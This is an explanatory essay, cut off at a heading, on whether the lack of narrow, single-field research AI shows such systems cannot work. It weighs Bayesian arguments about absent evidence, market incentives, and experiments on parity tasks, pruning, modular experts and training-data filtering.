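# Does the dominance of general-purpose AI show that narrow research AI cannot work?

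## What is a narrow research AI, and what has been built so far?

A narrow research AI is a system that is useful for research in one field and lacks strong abilities outside it. A narrow system for chemistry might propose a reaction, plan the experiment and interpret the result, but it would be no help with a tax return or malware. Scientists who want help with open-ended work mostly use general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from broad data and can do many unrelated tasks.

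People are interested in narrow AI partly because of cost and partly because of safety. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, pointed out that a coding assistant contains a great deal of knowledge that no programmer needs, and that a narrower system might have fewer dangerous capabilities and be easier to inspect. In 2022, OpenAI expected "narrower" systems to be enough to help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The safety argument has a limit, since a narrow biology system would still carry the hazards of biology. Still, many people would want such systems if they could do the research. No comparable assistant confined to one field is known, and some observers infer that none can work.

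### How general-purpose models are made

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of those connections (the weights) so that the network makes fewer mistakes.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers run huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network, which gradually learns patterns that are useful for many tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

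Fine-tuning comes afterwards and usually costs far less. Developers train the model further on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of radiological images, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. In distillation, an inexpensive variety of fine-tuning, they train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher".

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the computing cost of a leading model at about $500 million.

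A narrow model can take a large amount of compute to train. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, the European Union's AI law, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission allows exceptions for models above that threshold that can do only a narrow range of tasks, and for models below it that can do a wide range. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes weather forecasting and gaming models among its examples of specialised models above the threshold.

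### Narrow in capability, or only in use

A company can put a general-purpose model behind an interface that offers only chemistry. The product is then narrow, but the model underneath can still do everything it could do before. Claude Science, which Anthropic announced on June 30, 2026, is specialised in this way. Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* describes it as the company's general model packaged with more than 60 ready-made connections to workflows in genomics, protein science, structural biology and other fields. Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist who had early access, called it his first experience of "a truly agentic AI that was made for my field" ("agentic" means able to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools). His remark is a fair description of the product but would be wrong about the model, and the two are easy to confuse when someone asks whether specialised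 research assistants exist.

An adapted specialist goes a step further. The developer gives a general-purpose model additional training in one field, which changes the model itself. This may weaken some unrelated skills, but the model keeps most of its breadth because nobody has tried to remove it. European regulators also think fine-tuning usually changes little. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

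There are only two ways to build a system that is narrow in capability. A developer can train a model from the start on data from one field, or cut down a broad model by deleting parts of the network (pruning) or by training it until unwanted skills disappear (unlearning). Verifying that a cut-down model is narrow is harder than it sounds. Michaud and colleagues pruned a small language model to specialise it in Python code, but acknowledged that they had not measured what it could still do outside Python. The pruned model was smaller and good at Python, but showing that it was also narrow would require testing it on everything else.

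The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's predictor of molecular structures, as "general-purpose" because such models can be adapted to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. But these tasks are all within molecular biology. AlphaFold 3 is narrow in the sense that matters for the argument about narrow research AI, because it lacks abilities outside its field, such as summarising a paper or writing a computer program. Counting it as general-purpose makes the record of narrow AI look much weaker than it is.

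### Tools and assistants

AlphaFold is also a research tool, meaning a system that answers one fixed kind of question. The researcher supplies the components of a molecular complex and receives a predicted structure. She has to decide for herself whether that complex is worth studying, what experiment should follow, and whether the prediction bears on her hypothesis.

A research assistant helps with those decisions, including choosing questions, designing studies and interpreting results. In Google's AI Co-Scientist, a prominent example, several software agents, all running on Gemini, generate hypotheses, criticise one another's proposals and revise the ones that survive. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that laboratory experiments have since supported some of its biomedical hypotheses. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) makes a similar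 distinction. It classes AlphaFold 3 and the materials-discovery model GNoME as specialised scientific models, and puts general models such as GPT-5 and multi-agent systems such as Co-Scientist in separate categories.

Specialised tools are plentiful. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models across the disciplines, sampled 15 million interactions with Gemini and surveyed over 600 scientists. They found that language models and specialised models complement each other. Scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, classification and generating data within a field. Most of the team works for Google, and the study uses Gemini to represent all language models, so users of other products may divide their work differently. The inventory also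 doesn't measure how good each model is. Still, its size is enough to show that science has some demand for specialised AI, although specialised assistants are lacking.

### Has anyone built a narrow assistant?

The systems that now serve as research assistants are built on general-purpose models. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) lists the best known as the AI Scientist series, which automates idea generation and paper drafting, Google's Co-Scientist, and OpenAI's deep research agent, which carries out multi-step literature reviews. All of them run on large language models. Michaud and colleagues made a broader claim in 2025, that "the most competent AI systems in *any* particular domain are general systems". This is too strong, since AlphaFold is an obvious exception and they themselves observed that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad body of text. Whether the claim holds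 for research assistants still needs to be checked against the candidate systems.

The nearest commercial candidate is GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI describes in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) as a "purpose-built" model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine. OpenAI has offered it to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026. It is an assistant that gathers evidence, proposes hypotheses and plans experiments. But according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI built it on its newest internal models, which makes it an adapted specialist.

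It is hard to say how much the training in biology improved GPT-Rosalind. Financial Express' *What is OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind and how it differs from Google DeepMind AlphaFold* reported that in OpenAI's early evaluations, the model beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of laboratory-related skills such as finding literature and designing protocols. If GPT-Rosalind was built from a model newer than GPT-5.4, some of that advantage may have come from the newer model rather than the training in biology.

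SAIL, an open model from IQuest Research, is harder to classify. *SAIL* (2026) describes a fairly small system for literature research, scientific coding and multi-step investigations, with 35 billion parameters (adjustable weights), of which 3 billion are active at a time. Its developers report results competitive with those of much larger open models. SAIL specialises in research as an activity, across the sciences, rather than in one field. General models also played a large part in its development, since agents built on leading AI systems diagnosed its failures and wrote new training tasks to address them. Such help would not disqualify a future system. A chemistry assistant that learned from a general model but had no strong abilities outside chemistry would still be narrow in capability, and it would still show that a narrow design can do the work.

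Gupta (2026), an independent researcher, trained a language model of 1.36 billion parameters from scratch on scientific material alone, using the source files of papers in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics. He used two graphics processors and reported 24 experimental runs. Most of his findings concern data preparation, training stability and storage. His project shows that one person can now carry out narrow pretraining on a small scale. He did not intend the model to be a research assistant, and the project provides almost no evidence about what the same approach would produce with a thousand times the resources.

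The best counterexample is much older and contains no language model. In 2009 a team from Aberystwyth and Cambridge described a robot scientist named Adam in *The Automation of Science*. Adam worked on orphan enzymes in baker's yeast, for which biologists know the chemical reaction but not the gene. The team first wrote a logical model of yeast metabolism by hand. From this model and a database of known genes, the software proposed which gene might encode each orphan enzyme. It then made predictions from each proposal, for example that a strain without the gene would grow differently when given a particular nutrient. Laboratory robots grew the strains and measured them, and the software compared the growth curves with the predictions. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Those that passed the team's statistical test included 12 that had no earlier evidence. For one enzyme, the researchers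 purified the proteins and confirmed all three genes Adam had proposed.

Adam was narrow in capability, yet it formed hypotheses, designed experiments and interpreted results, so at least one narrow system has done research. But it worked on a single type of question, which people had chosen in advance and encoded at some length, and its makers described the knowledge it produced as modest. It resembles an assistant in the steps it carried out, though its range of questions was closer to a tool's.

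Many narrow research tools exist, and some are excellent. At least one narrow system has run the whole cycle from hypothesis to result on a fixed type of problem. But the assistants that scientists now use for open-ended research are general-purpose models or adaptations of them, and no system with narrow capabilities is known to do comparable work, even within one field.

### Three explanations for the gap

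The argument in question is that nobody has built a narrow research assistant, so one cannot work. There are at least three different situations in which nobody would have built one.

A narrow assistant may be **infeasible**, meaning that no narrow design would do the research at a realistic cost. Perhaps judging which experiment is worth running requires so much general knowledge and reasoning that any system able to do it would not be narrow.

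A narrow research AI may be **uncompetitive**, meaning it would work, but at higher cost or lower quality than a general-purpose model. The cost penalty is the extra cost of getting the same research output from the narrow system.

A narrow design may instead be **unincentivized**, meaning that it would work at acceptable cost but nobody able to build it would gain enough by doing so. A company that already sells a general model to chemists might earn little more by building them a separate one, while the university department that wants one cannot pay for the training.

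Suppose, for illustration, that a general model provides a certain amount of useful chemistry research for $1 million a year. If a narrow assistant is infeasible, no sum that a government or company could realistically raise will buy the same research from a narrow system. If it is uncompetitive, the same research might cost $3 million a year. If it is unincentivized, the research might cost $1.1 million, which a funder worried about safety would happily pay, and the system is missing only because no developer has a reason to build it. The difference between uncompetitive and unincentivized is a matter of degree, since even a small extra cost is often enough to deter developers. The answer may also vary between sciences, so a narrow assistant for yeast genetics could be merely unprofitable while one for alignment research is infeasible.

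A government or foundation that wants narrow systems on safety grounds needs to know which explanation is right. If the obstacle is incentives, a grant, a guaranteed purchase or a rule favouring narrow systems could get a narrow assistant built, and the public cost might be modest. If narrow systems are uncompetitive, the same measures would still work, but someone would have to keep making up for the systems' disadvantage for as long as they were in use, and that disadvantage would grow if general models improved faster. If narrow systems are infeasible, the subsidy would be wasted. A rule confining laboratories to them would be worse, because it would take away general assistants without replacing them.

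## How much does the absence of a narrow research assistant prove?

Nobody seems to have built a narrow assistant for open-ended research, and people who think such a system is infeasible treat this as their main evidence. Stephens (2011) showed in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that absence of evidence usually is evidence of absence, contrary to a common reply. Suppose someone looks for bear tracks around a cabin, and tracks are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has. Finding no tracks then makes a visit less probable, though the proof doesn't show by how much.

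An absence can also prove nothing. If nobody looks for bear tracks, nobody will see any, whether or not a bear came. The same is true if a friend staying in the cabin always covers them up. Trying to build a narrow assistant is like looking for tracks. If no one has tried, there would be no narrow assistant today even if one were feasible.

### Counting the attempts

A simple model shows how much each failure should count. Suppose developers have made N serious attempts, meaning projects with enough money, data, talent and time that they would probably have succeeded if success were possible at their scale. Let p be the chance that one such attempt succeeds if a narrow assistant is feasible. It can be well below one half, because a feasible system might need a bigger project or a different design. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ if a narrow assistant is feasible and the attempts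 are independent, and 1 if it is infeasible.

By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the odds of infeasibility change by the ratio of those two chances:

odds after = odds before × 1 / (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to build a narrow research assistant has a 20% chance of success if one is feasible, and that the initial probability of infeasibility is 50%. Each failure then multiplies the odds of infeasibility by 1.25, so the probability rises to 56% after one failure, 66% after three and 90% after ten. If nobody makes an attempt, it stays at 50% however many years pass.

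The reality may be close to that last case. Neither GPT-Rosalind nor SAIL is confined to one field, and Gupta was not trying to build an assistant. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a language model that only analyses one type of beam and starts repeating itself if a user asks about history or general physics, but that model was not meant to be a research assistant either. Specialised scientific tools have a longer record, and some of those projects may count as attempts. But if there have been no attempts at a narrow research assistant, or only one, the absence raises the probability that such an assistant cannot work from 50% to 56% at most.

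If nobody has tried to build a narrow research assistant, someone who starts out 80% confident that such assistants are infeasible would remain 80% confident after learning that none exists. She may have good reasons for her initial confidence, such as a belief that judging experiments takes broad knowledge, but the absence of narrow assistants adds nothing to those reasons.

Weak evidence of this kind can still be useful. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, points out that scientists who study the distant past often use absences as evidence even where they had little hope of finding anything. He defends this because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. For narrow AI, those assumptions are that somebody tried to build a research assistant of this kind and that somebody had a reason to.

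### Why ten failures may count as three

The value of p is a guess. Tom Davidson faced a similar difficulty in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He was estimating when artificial general intelligence might arrive, given that nobody had yet built it. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional method, gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. Davidson considered this implausibly high, so he used common sense and comparable cases to choose a lower starting chance. He also chose how many "virtual successes" to assume. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that this number controls how quickly the estimate changes after each failure.

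The same method works for narrow assistants. With a starting chance of 20% and one virtual success, the chance that N attempts all fail is 4/(4 + N) instead of 0.8ᴺ. Ten failures then raise the probability of infeasibility to 78%, compared with 90% in the simple model. The evidence is weaker because each failure also lowers the estimate of p, which makes the next failure less surprising.

A bigger problem is that the attempts may not be independent. Suppose every team trains a model from scratch on scientific papers. There is an even chance that this method cannot work, although some other narrow design would, and if the method can work, each attempt has a 40% chance of success. The first attempt still has a 20% chance overall. But ten failures now give only a 67% probability that narrow research AI cannot work, about the same as three independent failures. Further failures with the same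 method could never raise that probability above two-thirds, because they would not count against the other designs.

The table gives, for each set of assumptions, the probability that a narrow assistant is infeasible. All the figures are illustrative and assume a starting probability of 50%.

| Failed attempts | Independent, p = 0.2 | p uncertain, averaging 0.2 | One shared method |
|---|---|---|---|
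| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 66% | 64% | 62% |
| 10 | 90% | 78% | 67% |

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's article, rejected this approach, arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a chance of success that carries over to later trials. The objection has some force here, since a project in 2023 and a project in 2026 would not have had the same chance of success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent improvements have come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from extra computing power during use. A narrow project that failed without those methods would be poor evidence about one that had them. The model is useful for seeing how quickly evidence builds up, but nobody could use it to defend a particular percentage.

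The period of observation is also short. In a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson said that milestones took more than 50 years on average even in the best examples he could list of quick and dramatic technological progress, and his list left out the many projects that failed. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns that the rule performs especially badly when success is expected to take a long time and the record is short. General-purpose research assistants have been useful for only a few years, so even a well-funded narrow project might not have had time to catch up.

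The count may also miss failures, because a drug company that spent heavily on a narrow assistant and gave up would have little reason to announce it. If there were two hidden failures in addition to one public one, the simple model would give 66% instead of 56%. Hidden successes have the opposite effect. If outsiders heard about only half of all successes, ten attempts with no public success would give 74% instead of 90%. Hidden failures are probably more common than hidden successes, since a company with a working system can usually make money by selling it.

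Philosophers of science have debated a similar inference in physics, where some people defend string theory partly because nobody has found a good alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013) asked when the failure to find an alternative supports a theory. Dawid and colleagues wrote in a summary for Oxford University Press's blog that when many clever scientists look for an alternative and fail, we should expect fewer alternatives to exist, which makes the theory more probable. For AI, the theory would be that broad training is the only way to build a research assistant.

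Failure to find an alternative may also mean that the problem is hard. The original proof assumed that the number of alternatives does not depend on the complexity of the problem, although *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proved a more general version without that assumption. Tushar Menon objected that the argument carries weight only if it starts from contrived assumptions about how many alternatives there are. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the necessary assumptions are plausible in a successful research field. His reply gives little support to the case against narrow AI. AI is a successful field, but its recent success has come from general models, and there is not much sign that its best researchers have been looking for a narrow alternative.

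### Developers who decide not to try

In the model so far, a lack of attempts counts as no evidence. This may be too favorable to narrow AI, because developers may have had good reason not to try it. They run small experiments that they never publish, and they know better than outsiders what training costs and what it achieves.

Suppose the probability that developers wouldn't try to build a narrow assistant is 0.9 if it is infeasible and 0.6 if it is feasible. Their decision not to try then multiplies the odds of infeasibility by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises a 50% probability of infeasibility to 60%. In this example, a decision not to try is stronger evidence of infeasibility than one failed attempt.

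The multiplier can be applied once for each developer only if the developers decided independently. Five independent decisions would multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise the probability to 88%. But the leading developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and watch one another's products. If all five are acting on the same belief, their decisions together are only slightly stronger evidence than a single decision.

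The multiplier also depends on what developers would do if a narrow assistant were feasible. If it would earn them very little, they would nearly always choose not to build it, so its absence would be only weak evidence that it is infeasible. Raising the probability that they abstain despite feasibility from 0.6 to 0.88 leaves the odds almost even, with infeasibility at just under 51%. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a psychological study of how people learn from absences, starts from the same principle that an absence should count for more the less one expected it.

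Developers' statements give some indication of what they believed. In 2022, OpenAI predicted that narrower systems would be enough for alignment research, so if it was avoiding them then, it clearly had a reason other than thinking they could not work.

### If it worked, would someone have sold it?

Many people argue that if narrow assistants worked, somebody would have made money from them. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) illustrates this reasoning with two examples. A $20 bill will not lie on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week, because thousands of people would have had the chance to pick it up. And a city full of rich people who love Thai food, with skilled chefs and cheap ingredients, will have a Thai restaurant unless there is some special reason it doesn't, such as a ban.

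Alexander points out that the same reasoning would prove that American health care is not overpriced, because if it were, an entrepreneur would have opened cheaper hospitals and taken all the patients. He was reviewing Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about why obvious problems go unsolved. Yudkowsky argues that people compete fiercely for money and prestige, so easy ways to get them disappear quickly. But an opportunity to do something else of value can stay open for decades if the people who could take it would gain nothing from it.

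One of the book's examples is a formula for babies who need intravenous feeding. In Alexander's retelling, the American version contained the wrong kinds of fat, and about a third of the babies who received it died of liver or brain damage. Doctors had known for decades that other, cheap fats were better, but the regulator had approved only the old formula, and the families were too few to force a change. This example doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's other well-known one, which is less secure. He claims that the Bank of Japan persisted with a policy that cost the country trillions of dollars. Matthew Barnett disputes this in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* and argues that the mistake undermines a key point of the book.

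Yudkowsky sorts such failures into three groups, and a narrow research assistant could plausibly belong to any of them. In the first, the people who decide are not the ones who benefit. A narrow system's safety would mostly benefit the public, while the developer would bear the cost. In the second, decision-makers cannot get reliable information that others have. A laboratory that wanted a narrow system would struggle to check that a product was narrow, so an honest developer might be unable to charge extra for it. In the third, several things have to change at once. A project might need a developer, a funder and a group of scientists willing to switch, none of whom would move first.

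It is easy to tell a story like this about almost anything that does not exist. A 2017 review on the Bayesian Investor blog, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria*, notes that if such problems were obvious to the average voter, someone would probably have fixed them. People who claim to have found one should therefore have decent evidence that they know better.

In Yudkowsky's own model, researchers care only about citations, while the people who award grants want to save lives. A project that would save many lives but earn few citations goes undone only until one altruistic researcher applies for the money. The absence of narrow assistants might end just as easily. If one would cost little more than a general system, a single wealthy foundation that cared about safety could pay for it. So anyone who blames companies' incentives also has to explain why no such funder has stepped in, and one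 possible explanation is that the price is too high.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues on economic grounds that models which are too costly or inaccurate in the areas that matter will lose out to specialised ones. This has not happened so far with open-ended research assistants, which is a reason to doubt that narrow systems have a large commercial advantage. It is only weak evidence that they would fail at research, since a product can work well and still lose money.

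### Why two explanations are too few

The debate over why there is no narrow research assistant is often limited to two explanations, that one cannot work or that nobody has a reason to build one. Any evidence against one explanation then looks like evidence for the other.

In the earlier example, chemistry research from a general model costs $1 million a year. If a foundation offers $1.5 million for the same research from a narrow system and no developer accepts, the research may be infeasible for a narrow system. But developers would also refuse if a narrow system could do the research for $3 million, which would make it feasible but uncompetitive. The foundation has therefore learned only that the cost penalty is more than 50%.

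Conversely, a working narrow assistant would not prove that incentives were the only thing missing. If it cost $3 million a year to run, for example, a one-off prize for building it would not keep it in use.

The next table adds a fourth possibility, that a narrow assistant would work and make money for its developer. Each possibility starts at 25%, and the chances in the middle column are again only illustrative.

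| If a narrow assistant is... | Chance that nobody builds one | Probability after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| infeasible | 100% | 34% |
| uncompetitive | 95% | 32% |
| unincentivized | 90% | 31% |
| profitable | 10% | 3% |

The absence of a narrow research assistant nearly eliminates the profitable case and makes the other three more likely by almost equal amounts. The probability of infeasibility rises from 25% to 34%, but infeasibility is still barely more likely than either of the other two remaining cases. Someone who had considered only infeasibility and the profitable case would have raised the probability of infeasibility from 50% to 91% on the same evidence.

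A failed attempt to build a narrow assistant can be more informative than the mere absence of one, but only about budgets up to its own. Suppose four possibilities are equally likely: building a narrow assistant takes $50 million, $500 million or $5 billion, or no amount of money is enough. A $50 million project then fails, and it was run well enough that it would certainly have succeeded if $50 million were enough. The failure rules out the first possibility and raises the probability of each of the others to one-third. It is still twice as likely that a narrow assistant would work with more money as that it would never work.

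## Can a model learn research skills without broad training?

The technical argument that narrow research AI is infeasible is that a model must learn a lot outside a field before it can do good research in it. A chemist uses knowledge of statistics, how instruments fail and what colleagues will find convincing to decide whether an experiment is worth running. If models can learn this kind of judgement only from very broad training, a developer who trains one on chemistry alone will fail at any realistic budget.

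The clearest experimental evidence for this view comes from Michaud and colleagues, who found a narrow task that their neural networks could learn only when they were also trained on other tasks.

### A task that networks could not learn alone

The task is to determine parity, which means whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Each example begins with a few control digits that indicate which of the later digits count. The table shows a small version with three control digits and three groups of three digits.

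| Control digits | Group A | Group B | Group C | What counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 | A | even |
| 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 | B | odd |
| 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 | C | even |
| 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 | all nine digits | odd |

The first three rows are simple tasks, and the last is a composite of them. A network that can already do the simple tasks only has to combine their three results to do the composite task. But the training data doesn't specify which digits belong to which group, so the network has to learn this from examples and their answers.

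In the main experiment, 64 digits followed the control digits. Four groups of four mattered, and the composite task was to find the parity of all 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them had learned the composite task, typically needing no more than 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. The successful networks had no extra practice at the composite task, which made up only a fifth of their examples.

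The composite task is hard to learn directly because partial progress doesn't improve a network's accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 digits does no better than guessing, since the missing digit reverses the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network doesn't try them one by one, but the numbers give an idea of how much harder the larger search is. Once the network has learned the simple tasks, it can treat the composite one as a parity problem with four digits instead of 16.

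If this explanation is right, a second hidden layer (a layer between input and output) should help by combining the results of the first. Of the networks with two hidden layers, 27 of 40 learned the composite task, compared with 19 of 40 with one. The networks with one hidden layer also took much longer. Widening that layer until the two designs had about the same number of weights didn't close the gap. But 19 is still far more than zero, so the mixture must also have helped in some way that doesn't depend on a second layer.

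Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects as strong. They add that in many domains people do train specialised models on that domain's data alone. Parity is close to a worst case. In chemistry, a model that has learned half of what determines whether a reaction works will predict better than one that has learned nothing, so training can improve it step by step. The experiment shows that narrow training can fail completely on a task that broader training makes learnable, but not that chemistry is such a task.

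### Prerequisites and unrelated knowledge

Broad training in this experiment meant training on four simpler tasks, each a component of the hard task. The result suggests that a model may need to learn the prerequisites of a skill, but it gives no reason to think that a model needs unrelated knowledge, such as Roman history for a chemistry model.

A developer could therefore add the prerequisites of chemistry to the training data and leave out the rest, but many of these prerequisites are also useful in other fields. A chemistry assistant has to read English, calculate, analyse data and write some code, and each of these skills makes it a little less narrow. How much this matters depends on how strong the skills have to be. Writing a short script to plot a reaction rate takes far less programming skill than finding a security flaw in an operating system.

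Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, turned the idea of prerequisites into a mathematical model of how language models learn. In their model, a language model learns concepts from texts, and these concepts make skills possible. Skills are arranged in levels, and a language model acquires an advanced skill only if it has learned all the prerequisite skills on the level below and at least one concept connected with the advanced skill.

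According to the theory, a language model can also combine two skills if it has their prerequisites and has seen them together often enough. It can even combine skills it has never seen together, if a chain of pairs it has seen together connects them. Suppose many texts combine reading graphs with statistics, and many others combine statistics with planning experiments. The model can then use graphs to plan experiments, even if no text does both. A developer who removed statistics from the training data because it wasn't chemistry would break this chain.

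In the theory, a larger training set contains more of these pairs. Past a certain size, most skills become connected and the ability to combine them appears quite suddenly. The developer of a narrow model might never collect enough text to reach that size. But a narrow model has fewer skills to connect, and its texts would pair the same ones repeatedly. Which effect is larger presumably differs between fields.

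The theory assumes that skills are separate and have definite prerequisites, so it can't be evidence for that view. Its main test was whether it could reproduce known patterns, such as the rule that model size and the amount of training data should grow in proportion. But it does show that broad training could be necessary even if intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, provided enough of them depend on one another.

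### Cutting down a general model

If a model needs broad training to learn a skill, a developer could train it broadly first and remove the unneeded skills later. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated composite parity tasks, each with its own three simple tasks. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first composite task, hoping to keep it and lose the second. But the two were often entangled, and even after the heaviest pruning that preserved the first task, a little extra training often brought back some of the second. Whether the tasks could be cleanly separated depended on the network's random initial weights.

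Pruning worked better when they first trained the network further on the first task while penalising it for every neuron it used, which pushed the neurons that weren't helping towards zero. They could then prune more heavily, and they could not bring back the second task at any level of pruning. So a small network with an artificial task can be trained broadly and then made narrow.

The next test used a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and a real narrow task, predicting the next piece of text in Python files. Michaud and colleagues compared three ways to get a small Python model:

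- They pruned Llama-3.2-1B and then trained what was left on Python to repair the damage.
- They distilled a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, into a new network.
- They trained a new network on Python alone.

At a given model size, pruning reached the same accuracy with much less data than the other two methods. Pruning also did better in a smaller test, in which networks had to recognise handwritten even digits.

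This is weaker evidence against narrow training than it may seem, because the pruned model started with everything Llama had learned from Meta's original training, and the comparison counted only the data used afterwards. It shows that someone who already has a general model should probably reuse it, but not how much training a narrow model would need if nobody had trained a general one first. The experiments were also small, with a single graphics processor for each run, and Michaud and colleagues say their models could probably have been better.

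A more worrying result for anyone who wants narrow systems is that deleting parts of Llama at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that mattered least to Python. The random method was worse at first, but the difference disappeared during repair training. In one comparison, the carefully pruned model took 5,365 training steps to recover the original model's accuracy, and by then the randomly pruned one had almost the same accuracy. Llama doesn't seem to have a set of Python neurons that someone could keep while deleting the rest.

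This makes the lack of any test outside Python a serious gap, because we can't tell whether the repair training overwrote most of what Llama knew about other subjects or left a smaller general model that happens to be good at Python.

### Models built to come apart

The entanglement may result partly from how developers usually train models. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model designed to have parts that are easier to separate. They used a mixture-of-experts design, in which a language model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation. Text on any subject contains both, so processing it requires nearly all the experts.

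Wang and colleagues added one rule to the training, which was that all the tokens in a document had to use experts from the same limited pool, though different documents could use different pools. Since most documents cover one subject, groups of experts formed for subjects such as mathematics and biology, without anyone labelling the texts.

The model had 14 billion parameters, of which it used 1 billion at a time, and trained on a trillion tokens. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, scores in that subject fell by about 1 percentage point. With an eighth, they fell by about 3. In an ordinary model with the same design, scores fell by 10 and 15 points. A single example question was enough to pick a good set of experts. With all its experts, the model performed about as well as the ordinary one. It scored 42.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice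 exam covering many subjects, compared with 42.4%, but did slightly worse on most of the other tests.

These scores are low, since guessing on MMLU earns 25%. Answering exam questions is also much easier than planning research. And a group of experts is not necessarily narrow, because every group keeps the parts that all subjects share, including one expert that is always active and the layers that relate words to one another. A biology group with an eighth of the experts may therefore have much more than an eighth of the model's abilities. But the experiment suggests that developers can separate knowledge of different subjects if they plan for it from the beginning.

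### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Several groups have removed one subject from a model's knowledge and measured the effect on other subjects. Most of them want models that cannot help with weapons, but their results also show how much one field depends on another.

The simplest method is to delete the subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out documents about biology that could be misused. Their stronger filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. In the last phase of training, a gentler version used a small language model to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics,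 and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual tokens, so they could filter a sentence about a disease out of a news article and keep the rest. In one version, the model could still read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In another, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

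The second version worked best. At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000th of the computing power. For a model trained with whole documents removed, the figure was about 1/30th. The token-filtered models did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology than an unfiltered model, but Rathi and Radford saw no loss in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

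Biology, the subject closest to medicine, was the only other subject to suffer, and its loss was small. This is roughly what one would expect if knowledge consists of many parts and nearby subjects share some of them. Rathi and Radford nevertheless describe filtering as a blunt instrument. Their filter detected medical knowledge, but they wanted to remove medical ability, which a model may learn from texts that never mention medicine. They also warn that much larger models might learn a forbidden subject from the few examples the filter misses.

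Filtering removes knowledge much more thoroughly than unlearning does. O'Brien and colleagues continued training their filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted relearning it. In earlier work, a few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo protections added after training. This matters to a funder who wants narrow systems for safety, because a narrow system offers little protection if anyone can easily make it general again.

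### Putting a subject where someone can remove it

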